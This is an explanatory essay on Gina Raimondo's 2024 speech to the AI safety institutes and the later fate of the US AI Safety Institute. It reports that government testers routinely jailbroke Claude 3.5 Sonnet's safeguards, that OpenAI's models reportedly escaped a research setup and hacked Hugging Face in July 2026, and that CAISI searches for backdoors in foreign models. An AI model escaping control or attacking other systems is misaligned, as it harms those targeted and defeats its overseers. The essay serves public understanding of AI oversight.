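# Gina Raimondo's November 2024 speech to the AI safety institutes, and what followed

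## The San Francisco meeting and its political setting

On 20 November 2024 Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, gave the keynote speech at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) in San Francisco. The Network's members were government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that study the risks of advanced AI models. Raimondo told them that safety helps innovation and is not a partisan issue, and that developers should not release models that endanger people. Two weeks earlier Donald Trump had won the presidential election on a platform that included repealing President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Raimondo's department had set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) to help carry out that order, so the American hosts could not promise to attend the next meeting.

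### What an AI safety institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as the original type. All three are technical government offices that deal only with the safety of advanced AI and have no power to regulate. Their main work is safety evaluations, in which staff give a model a series of tasks to find out what it can do in dangerous fields, such as hacking or biological weapons. The institutes also research better tests, write guidelines for developers, and work with companies and other governments.

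Governments wanted AI safety institutes because companies were building models that officials had no way to evaluate independently. Companies can test their own models, but they have a conflict of interest because they also need to sell them. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, makes both points and compares the institutes to the US highway safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and gives them star ratings. Unlike the institutes, the highway agency can also order recalls.

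The AI safety institutes followed a British example. In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, and by November it had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it launched at a summit at Bletchley Park. The states at the summit declared their concern about deliberate misuse of the most capable models and about failures to control them. The US announced its own, smaller institute there. By October 2024, according to Araujo and his co-authors, Britain had given its institute around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

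Biden had signed his executive order two days before the American announcement. Among other things, it required developers of AI systems that posed serious risks to share their test results with the government, according to Rappler. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute would develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide environments in which researchers could test models. Commerce put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory more than 120 years old. NIST writes voluntary guidelines for companies, and the new institute did the same.

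No act of Congress had authorized the institute. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, says in its comparison of two pending bills, *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* (2024), that Biden's order authorized it. The founding announcement describes a looser tie, in which the institute would support duties that the order had assigned to the department. If so, repealing the order would remove those duties but not the institute, and this is what happened in January 2025, according to Meyer (2025) in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. But because the Biden administration had set up the institute by its own decision, the next administration could still close it the same way.

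### Testing by consent

The US AISI had no legal powers, so it needed the developers' permission to see their models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it in August 2024, when each signed a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release, work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, spoke of commitments from all the leading developers, as CSIS noted, but these two were the ones with published agreements.

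The most substantial result to date came out on 19 November, the day before the San Francisco meeting. In pre-deployment testing, the US and UK institutes had checked an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and had given the company their findings before it released the model on 22 October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks, which was fair because the institutes ran separate tests and published the results together.

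NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The testers compared the new model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. In biology, where only the US institute's results appeared, it answered research questions about as well as the other models but, in most cases, much worse than human experts. With bioinformatics software it did better, and sometimes beat the experts. It solved 32.5% of the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model, but led by 36% to 29% on the British institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks. It was also better than the others at improving machine-learning models, a skill that could speed up AI development. It averaged 57% on these tasks, where 100% is the best improvement humans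 had made, and the next best model averaged 48%.

The US testers got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The British testers added jailbreaks of their own and reported that users could get round the safeguards "routinely". (TIME's report on the meeting attributed this stronger wording to both institutes.) Both institutes said earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

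NIST called the findings preliminary, because time and resources had been short, and warned that some of the smaller differences might be noise. The institutes set no pass mark, and Anthropic could have released the model whatever they found. The exercise showed that a private company would let two governments test an unreleased model and then publish an unflattering account of its safeguards. NIST later reported a similar exercise with OpenAI's o1.

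### From Seoul to the Presidio

The Network began as a sentence in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which ten countries and the EU endorsed at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They stated a "shared ambition" to develop a network and listed possible joint work, such as sharing information about models or building tests, but set no budget or dates.

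The UK and US governments each described the Network in a way that favoured their own role. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* presented heads of government as following a British example. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* focused on Raimondo's plan to help launch the Network and to bring the institutes together near San Francisco, where the US AISI had recently established a presence.

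In September, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the meeting's date and the network's initial members in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Inaugural Convening of International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco* (2024). The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list left out Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, and included Kenya, which had not. Raimondo and Blinken gave no reason for this in the announcement. The EU took part through its AI Office, which enforces a law, while the American and British institutes relied on voluntary cooperation.

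The institutes met on 20 and 21 November in an old officers' club in the Presidio, a former army post that is now a park. The US AISI chaired the meeting. Officials, developers, academics and civil society groups attended, and IBM, Apple and Salesforce sent representatives. Axios' *AI's global safety dance* reported that regulators came from more than a dozen countries, so some were from outside the Network.

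NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists three technical subjects on the agenda: the risks of synthetic content (text, images, sound or video made by AI, including deepfakes), the testing of foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products build on), and risk assessment for advanced systems. Around the meeting, the members also announced research money, a trial joint test and a US taskforce on national security. On the second day, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued its mission statement, which names research, testing, guidance and inclusion as priorities. The statement qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

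Hong Yuen Poon, a senior official in Singapore's digital ministry, told the meeting that his government thought about the "missed use" of AI as well as its misuse. Axios saw this as a common concern among developing countries, which fear being left behind.

China was absent, and American politicians treated its absence as significant. In a recorded message, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, said that the Chinese Communist Party must not write the rules for AI. TIME noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model that same Wednesday, apparently the first to rival OpenAI's o1. The day before, a congressional advisory commission had called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI as capable as humans at every mental task. It is unclear whom China would have sent. A Chinese AI Safety Network nominally existed, but Araujo and his co-authors found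 little sign of government involvement in it.

### An institute without a law

In its July platform, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order" and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage on AI does not mention the institute. Three days after the election, experts told Fortune (2024) that repeal was the most obvious thing to expect from Trump on AI. They had less basis for predicting what he would do with the institute. The Associated Press (AP), whose story SecurityWeek ran as *US Gathers Allies to Talk AI Safety*, got no reply from Trump's transition team. Trump's first term gave the institute's supporters some reassurance. He signed the first executive order on AI in 2019 and later signed another on "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies, and the Biden administration kept those policies. But he signed both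 orders before ChatGPT was released and before Elon Musk, who worries about AI and was suing OpenAI, became an adviser.

Congress could have removed the doubt by giving the institute a basis in law, and two bills to do so had cleared their committees with bipartisan support. Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young led the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu led the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which a House committee approved two days after its introduction in September, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

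The Senate and House bills described rather different institutes. By the Future of Life Institute's account, the Senate bill allowed 30 staff appointments but no money, while the House bill allowed 15 appointments and $10 million for one year. The Senate bill created a programme of test facilities and barred China from any alliance until China met its trade commitments. An amendment added to it in committee would also stop federal agencies from promoting, for instance, the idea that AI should be designed equitably. The House bill was more open to foreign contacts, but it barred federal and state governments from regulating a company with information the company had given the institute. The Future of Life Institute objected strongly to this clause because officials would want to act if a test revealed a danger to national security.

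On 21 October, ITI, a technology trade association, and ARI, an advocacy group, sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to authorize the institute in law before the end of the year (ITI and ARI 2024). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Lockheed Martin and Palantir signed it, along with several groups that campaign for stricter AI safeguards. The signatories argued that other countries would otherwise write the rules. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called authorization "the single most important AI policy" that Congress could pass that year (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*). TechNet, another industry group, thanked the government for hosting the Network.

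The companies' support was real, but they risked little by giving it, because the institute could not stop them from releasing anything and the House bill limited regulatory use of their information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had endorsed that bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025. The Senate sponsors planned to reintroduce theirs in February 2026, for the institute under a new name, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

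### How the press told it

AP opened with Trump's vow and said the scientists in San Francisco could use some clarity. Axios reported that speakers barely mentioned the election in the opening session, though it was on many people's minds, and that the organizers worked to appear bipartisan, showing video messages from congressional leaders of both parties. Kelly told Axios that members of both parties had voted to fund the institute. TIME gave more space to China and the test of Claude, and mentioned Trump in only one sentence near the end.

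Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a question at the meeting by saying that governments "absolutely have to make the testing mandatory". The leading companies had published safety policies, but nobody could verify that they followed them, and Amodei did not think that public attention and employees' consciences would be enough. He expected AI that outperformed the smartest humans to arrive perhaps as early as 2026, which left little time. He also wanted the rules to stay flexible because the technology was changing so fast. Mandatory testing went well beyond anything his hosts were offering, as Raimondo had assured the same audience that the US AISI was not a regulator.

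Fortune also led with Amodei, but with remarks he made the same day at Cerebral Valley, a technology conference elsewhere in the city. Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*, reported that Amodei mocked the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that restricting AI means restricting mathematics. Amodei said that a brain is just math too.

Forecasts of what would happen to the institute diverged. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis told AP there was "no reason to believe that we’ll be doing a 180" on its work, since the two parties' policies already overlapped despite the rhetoric. Two weeks earlier, the Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) had predicted that Trump would "radically scale back" federal efforts to define best practice for the industry. MeriTalk, which covers government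 technology, wrote that the institute could be in jeopardy if Biden's order were revoked.

West's case rested on bipartisan support, but there was more hostility among Republicans than the video messages suggested. On 21 November, the meeting's second day, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, signed a letter to the Attorney General (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He was mainly targeting a British research centre that was about to hold its own safety conference in San Francisco with the UK institute. But he also complained that the administration was coordinating AI policy with Britain and the EU without explicit direction from Congress, and he treated talk of AI "safety" as a cover for censorship. According to FedScoop, Cruz did not release the letter until December, after the delegates had gone home.

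## What Raimondo argued, and how well the argument holds

The Commerce Department published the speech "as prepared for delivery", under the title *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*. Raimondo departed from this text on stage, and AP and TIME reporters wrote down some of what she said instead. Most of her changes were small, but a few affect the argument.

### Automation, choice and supply chains

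Raimondo began with jobs, arguing that earlier technologies had automated particular tasks and that the workers they displaced eventually found other jobs and became more productive. She thought AI was different because it could "replace the human mind", and with it all human work. She also mentioned deepfakes of children, bioterrorism and some experts' fear of human extinction.

She gave no evidence that AI would break the old pattern, and she has since moved closer to the usual view of automation. Technology "will create new jobs, but it takes a minute", she told an audience in Boston, according to Northeastern University's *Former commerce secretary says long-term bet on AI is good* (2026). Boak (2026), in *One of the Democratic Party’s brightest stars is co-founding a group*, cites a more pessimistic Boston Consulting Group estimate that as many as 25 million American jobs could disappear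 within five years. But unemployment was still historically low in November 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026), so the mass unemployment she feared had not arrived two years after the speech.

Raimondo said her main point was that people have a choice about what AI becomes. On stage she directed this at the developers in the audience, adding "You are the ones developing this technology" to her prepared text, as SecurityWeek reported. She asked why anyone would choose to let AI replace people, cause widespread unemployment or endanger global security.

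These things could happen without anyone choosing them, because a company that holds back may lose its customers to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure. Raimondo's next example was offshoring, which did harm that no company intended. American companies moved production abroad because it was cheaper. Prices fell and profits rose, but supply chains became brittle, workers lost their jobs and whole communities declined. In *America Cannot Withstand the Economic Shock That’s Coming*, Raimondo (2026) recalled that her own father lost his job of 30 years when the Bulova watch factory in Providence closed.

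The example is good evidence that markets can badly hurt people who had no say in the decisions. It is weaker evidence for an AI safety institute, because product testing would not have kept the factories open. When the federal government tried to bring chip manufacturing back in 2022, it used $52 billion of public money, which Raimondo helped win from Congress.

She also said that she did not want to slow innovation, while warning against "a single-minded focus on speed". In the prepared text, she called a heedless rush to advance AI "not the right or smart thing to do". On stage, according to TIME, she said that advancing AI was the right thing to do, then that reckless speed "isn't the smart thing to do". The spoken version is friendlier to the industry. In both versions she avoided the awkward point that a developer who waits for test results will sometimes release a model later than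 one who does not. She could have argued that the delay was worth it.

### Certification without a regulator

Raimondo offered two principles: developers should not release models that endanger people, and AI should serve people rather than the other way round. Under the first she set a strict rule: "If we can’t certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn’t be released." This rule requires somebody to show that a model is safe, even if nobody has found it dangerous. Yet a few paragraphs later she assured the audience that the US AISI was "not a regulator", and praised its voluntary testing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

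The institute could not have applied her rule, since it relied on voluntary cooperation and issued no certificates. Raimondo cited the new test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a sign of progress, but that model would have failed any certification that required safeguards to withstand publicly known jailbreaks, and its rivals probably would have too. She admitted that the science of testing was not yet "where we need to be". Taken literally, her rule would have kept most leading models off the market until the science improved, which she did not propose.

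The two statements are consistent if the rule is a standard of conduct for developers, which governments might enforce later. On this reading, a responsible company should not release a model that nobody can show to be safe. The institute invents the tests, and governments then agree on what Raimondo called "rules of the road", which some other body could enforce. This fits the order of the speech, in which she went straight from the rule to the science of testing and international best practice, and it fits NIST's role, which is to write standards and leave enforcement to others. But it also means that the rule bound nobody in November 2024, so Amodei's call for mandatory testing at the same meeting went much further.

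She may not have spoken the sentence. Neither AP nor TIME quoted it, though TIME quoted the milder principle that "We can’t release models that are going to endanger people".

A working certificate would need extensive testing and enforcement. A 2026 proposal in Tech Policy Press would set common standards and require testing of every model, including open Chinese models that anyone can download. To enforce this, the US would require cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that foreign open models had passed before hosting them. The agreements NIST announced in May 2026 were still about "voluntary product improvements".

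Raimondo has since stopped calling for a certificate but still calls for testing. In June 2026 she said that AI needs some regulation, especially on safety, and that "These models need to be tested by the government before they're released" (transcript in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, 2026). This is clearer than the speech, because a test required before release is no longer voluntary. She added that she "did this" as secretary, which overstates her record, since her institute had published agreements with only two companies and could not compel either of them.

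### Bigger than politics

In the prepared text Raimondo never names Trump. She calls the work "bigger than politics," arguing that nobody benefits if terrorists or other malicious groups get hold of dangerous AI. On stage she acknowledged the political situation more directly. "Politics is on everybody’s mind," she said. "I don’t want to talk about politics." She also broadened the claim, saying that it was in no party's interest for AI to be dangerous, whoever controlled it.

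Hardly anyone would disagree with what Raimondo said about terrorists, but the parties disagreed about what counts as a danger and who should decide. Ted Cruz, who regarded talk of "safety" as a cover for censorship, could accept all her remarks about terrorists and still want to close her institute.

### From safety to innovation

Raimondo answered people who feared that safety work would hold the industry back by saying, "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation." TIME reported that she then added a line that is not in the prepared text, "We need that virtuous cycle." This was the institute's standard argument. NIST had called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation" when it announced the testing agreements that August.

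Raimondo may well be right that safety breeds trust, but two years of government testing have not made AI popular. Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak said that AI was less popular than almost anything else one could think of, including politicians, according to the Hoover Institution. This does not refute her, because the public might have trusted AI even less without the tests. The distrust may also have other causes. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei for frightening people with talk of risk. Amodei replied that the cause was "a crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their promises, such as curing cancer. If Amodei is right, a safe product is not enough to win people over. An honest test can also lower trust in a product,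 as the findings on Claude's safeguards illustrate.

The link from trust to adoption looks weaker. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. Sales were growing this fast while the public disliked AI. A defender of Raimondo could answer that the customers who matter are businesses, and that they may trust Anthropic because it talks so much about safety and lets governments test its models. That is possible, but Kahn attributes the growth partly to demand for the company's coding tools, and a useful product would sell well with or without a government test. Sales can therefore rise without wide public trust, though we can't tell from the revenue figures how much trust contributed.

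Before she left office, Raimondo described another motive for adopting AI. In Rhode Island PBS's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Offers a Parting Shot at Trump*, she said every company was scrambling to work AI into its business because it feared being "left behind". A company with that fear will adopt AI whether or not it trusts the technology.

Distrust does seem to hurt the industry, though in a different way. Kahn reports that the public's dislike of AI has fed opposition to data centres around the country. People who use a chatbot at work may still vote against a data centre. Raimondo's argument might therefore be stronger if she had said that AI companies need public trust to build data centres.

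Adoption probably does lead to more innovation, since customers fund research and find faults that developers miss. But better models also attract more customers, so when sales and abilities rise together it is hard to tell which is causing the other. For a true cycle, innovation would also have to make AI safer. Raimondo gave no reason to expect that, and new abilities can create new dangers and make the old tests useless. She also left out the time and money that testing takes. Even if every step in her argument is right, safety work speeds up innovation overall only if the extra adoption outweighs that time and money.

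Her second argument was that safety work "avoids the risk of overly burdensome regulation". The idea is that a bad accident would provoke a harsh law, so preventing the accident protects the industry. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, similarly expected that if safety advocates regained their influence, it would probably be because something had gone wrong and the public had pushed back. Something did go wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a research setup and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The first response that Kahn describes came from OpenAI, which paused some of its training for two weeks and added controls. California had already passed a law on the most advanced models in 2025, so voluntary federal testing had not kept regulation away. But the law might have been tougher without that testing, and Raimondo had promised only a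 lower risk of burdensome regulation.

### Vance and Sacks

Vice President JD Vance made the opposing case at the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance argued that restricting AI now would protect the companies already in the lead and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He feared that too much regulation would deter innovators from taking necessary risks (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). His main evidence came from Europe, where small firms must pay to comply with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, or risk huge fines, and some simply block European users. He credited America's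 lead to its "open regulatory environment" and expected the United States to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion that would be spent on AI worldwide in 2028. He conceded that not all safety concerns would "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

Some in the business world welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called it "a much-needed paradigm shift". Raimondo had told the institutes that industry was "leading the way on safety", which was true of some companies, but others were glad to talk about something other than safety.

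The best reply to Vance is that his examples were laws on privacy and online content, while the US AISI tested models by consent, within the open environment he praised. His claim about investment has the same weakness as Raimondo's chain. The US also has advanced chip design and leading research, as he pointed out, so its lead does not prove that light regulation was the cause. His argument does have force against the certification rule, because large companies can afford a long approval process more easily than a start-up can. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described his own administration's turn toward testing. The tests were still voluntary, so Vance did not have to give up his objection to regulation.

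David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, criticized approval rules directly. Goldman describes him as the leader in Washington of the "accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible and believe that too much caution does more harm than good. Kahn recounts an August 2026 argument with Amodei in which Sacks said a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues. He said models would wait in line for testing and approval, and the US would fall behind China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". He also accused Anthropic of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, and argued that AI was "too powerful to centralize".

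Amodei answered the last charge well. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. On the remaining objection, the queue, Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that most people are happy for the government to license drivers. He is right that regulated industries can thrive, but restaurants don't compete with a foreign power, and a few months' delay matters much more in AI. A better reply is that only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a well-staffed office with fixed deadlines could keep the queue short. Raimondo's institute, with a dozen or so staff, was too small to do this.

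Kahn points out that Beijing already has stricter rules than Washington on labelling AI-generated content. Those rules do not make developers wait for a safety test, so Sacks could dismiss them. He would find it harder to dismiss the plans that The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in November. The two governments intended to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. The plans would not oblige China to test anything, but it was at least willing to discuss testing methods.

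### AI that serves people

About half of the speech is about the second principle, though reporters mostly passed over it. Raimondo asked her audience to take the threat of widespread unemployment seriously. She wanted new training programmes and wider access to technology, and was impatient with talk of "lifelong learning" that left the education system as it was. She said society should choose to use AI to supplement workers instead of replacing them entirely, and developers should build it "at a pace that allows us to adjust". She admitted that nobody had all the answers.

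She then described what AI could do if all went well. Developing a cancer drug takes years and billions of dollars, and by her figure 97% of these drugs never get through clinical trials. She said AI could help at almost every stage, and that bringing cures even one year sooner could save millions of lives. It could also read scans, so doctors catch diseases earlier, and take over paperwork, so doctors have more time for patients and teachers have more time for students.

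Raimondo's cancer example supports the accelerationists' best argument, which is that if a year's progress would save millions of lives, delaying it by a year would lose as many. She needed to explain why some delay is still worthwhile, perhaps because a catastrophe would kill even more people, or because a short test of a few models would hardly hold up cancer research. She gave neither reason and simply asked for both safety and speed.

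She was also addressing much of this to the wrong people, because the institutes had no say over wages, schools or how employers used AI. A new government body, however weak, existed to work on the first principle, but for the second she offered only a "challenge to everyone here". Vance denied that there was a problem, telling the Paris summit that AI "will never replace human beings".

### What she has said since leaving office

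Raimondo left office in January 2025, and jobs have since become her main subject. In a March 2026 essay for the New York Times, she made the practical proposals that her 2024 speech lacked. She called for a "grand bargain" in which employers identify the skills they need and create ways into jobs, while government pays for training and safety nets. A displaced accountant, for example, might take a four-month course and receive temporary insurance against a drop in wages. The reprint in DT Next also includes her suggestion that states try out taxes that reward companies for keeping workers and penalise layoffs.

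In June 2026 she and Eric Holcomb, the former Republican governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a non-profit that will test such ideas with state governments and employers. The measure of its success will be whether workers find and keep good jobs, according to the Rockefeller Foundation (2026). RAISE US started with more than $500 million. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that contributed, so some of the money for dealing with AI's damage to jobs comes from companies that may cause it.

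She has changed her mind about the pace of AI development, or at least her emphasis. In 2024 she wanted developers to move "at a pace that works for all humanity". In the March essay she wrote that the answer "isn’t to slow down A.I. innovation", and when the Masters of Scale interviewer raised the idea in June she said, "Slowing down AI, I don’t even know what that means, truthfully." She also asked how anyone could do it globally, a question that applies to her 2024 position too.

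Raimondo still makes other arguments from the speech. She still uses the lost factories as a warning, and according to Social Justice Resource Center's *A Plan to Stop AI from Automating Our Decline*, her TED talk was about a country that wins the AI race and hollows itself out. She still thinks that a backlash is the real threat to innovation, and told Masters of Scale that if things get bad enough, "the government will shut down AI". On China she has gone further than the 2024 meeting, which her department helped to convene and which China did not attend. Raimondo (2026) argued in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* that Washington should work with Beijing on the risks while trying to beat it on the technology.

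At Harvard in November 2026, Raimondo returned to her earlier question about choice. If AI were only going to put everyone out of work and cause endless biological and cyber security problems, she said, "we would be crazy to allow it to happen". But she said she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would do anything about lost jobs before a massive crisis.

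## What became of the US AI Safety Institute

Donald Trump repealed Biden's AI order within hours of returning to the White House in January 2025, but he left the US AISI in place. The repeal ended the only compulsory part of the federal system, developers' duty to share safety test results, so the government then depended entirely on what developers chose to share. Biden had based that duty on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The public learned little about how the requirement worked in practice, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, thought the repeal changed little else, because federal agencies had already written the reports Biden wanted.

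### Two new names

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as Commerce Secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), describes the centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

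His complaint, which echoes Ted Cruz's, does not fit an institute that had no power to regulate. It makes more sense as a signal to industry than as a description of the staff's work.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group ARI in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A year later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called it "more than cosmetic".

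MacKenzie was right about the basic functions. The centre stayed inside NIST, which told its advisory committee that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing (NIST (2025)). According to SSTI's summary of the announcement, the centre would still write guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers. But the full list of duties, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also supports Stanciuc. Staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They must also look for hidden backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The list does not mention models that escape their developers' control, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, although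 "such as" means the risks could include them.

Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave the centre many tasks. It contained more than 90 recommendations, and over 25 of them named NIST, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). Some were close to the US AISI's old work, such as developing the science of testing and keeping national security evaluations up to date. Among the new tasks, NIST was to publish, "as appropriate", studies of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

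By March 2026, when NIST gave that presentation, CAISI's first listed aim was to spread AI through the American economy. Raimondo had argued that safety would lead to adoption, but her successors made adoption an aim in its own right, and none of CAISI's five aims included the word "safety". ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported that in May NIST also removed the word from the name of the consortium of outside organizations that had formed around the institute.

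The second renaming followed Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. It had little to do with the centre itself. A week before the order, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and he had then let his social media followers choose between "super" and "superior" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Under the order, SI means whatever the law already defines as AI, at least until Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, drafts a new definition for Congress.

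By the next day NIST had changed the title of its general AI page to *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre still tests the same kinds of models, and the new name does not limit it to machines cleverer than people.

### Directors, staff and money

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. That month the press reported that NIST was about to dismiss hundreds of recent hires, and safety advocates feared the institute would lose much of its small staff. In the end NIST dismissed far fewer people, and the institute survived.

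In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the organization's director, then replaced him within days. Accounts of his removal differ. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon that the military could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

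Mitchell, writing in the conservative Daily Signal, gives a gentler version. Her sources said Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department decided "to go in another direction" and chose Chris Fall. The two versions differ mainly on whether Burns had started the job, and Mitchell does not explain why the department changed its mind. The Post's explanation is plausible given the fight with Anthropic, but it would mean the department vetted Burns carelessly, since he listed the company on his LinkedIn profile.

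Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had since worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organization. He resigned on 20 July 2026, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (Axios' *Scoop*). But the Commerce Department had mentioned no time limit in April, when it announced him as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become NIST director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department promised a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but there still wasn't one in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP story.

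The turnover matters more at CAISI than it would at a regulator. A regulator can demand documents no matter who runs it, but CAISI has to persuade companies to hand over valuable unreleased models, and the companies need to trust the people who receive them.

The centre gets $10 million a year, the same figure that Araujo and his co-authors gave for October 2024. AI models improved greatly in the two years between, so the same money had to cover much harder work. AP puts the centre's funding at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, though the leading American developers are far ahead of Britain's. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

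### More companies, fewer reports

The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 outlasted the administration that negotiated them. According to NIST's March 2026 presentation, staff working under such agreements share their results with the developer in confidence, and the companies waive their terms of service so that testers can try to jailbreak a model.

Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed on 5 May 2026 to submit new models for security testing before release, bringing the number of participating companies to five. Later that month, CAISI removed the details of the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Quartz. The testing seems to have continued, as in July Quartz still listed all five companies as working with the centre.

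Much of CAISI's published testing concerned Chinese models. It published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, a report on how DeepSeek's models advance Communist Party narratives, and a study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026.

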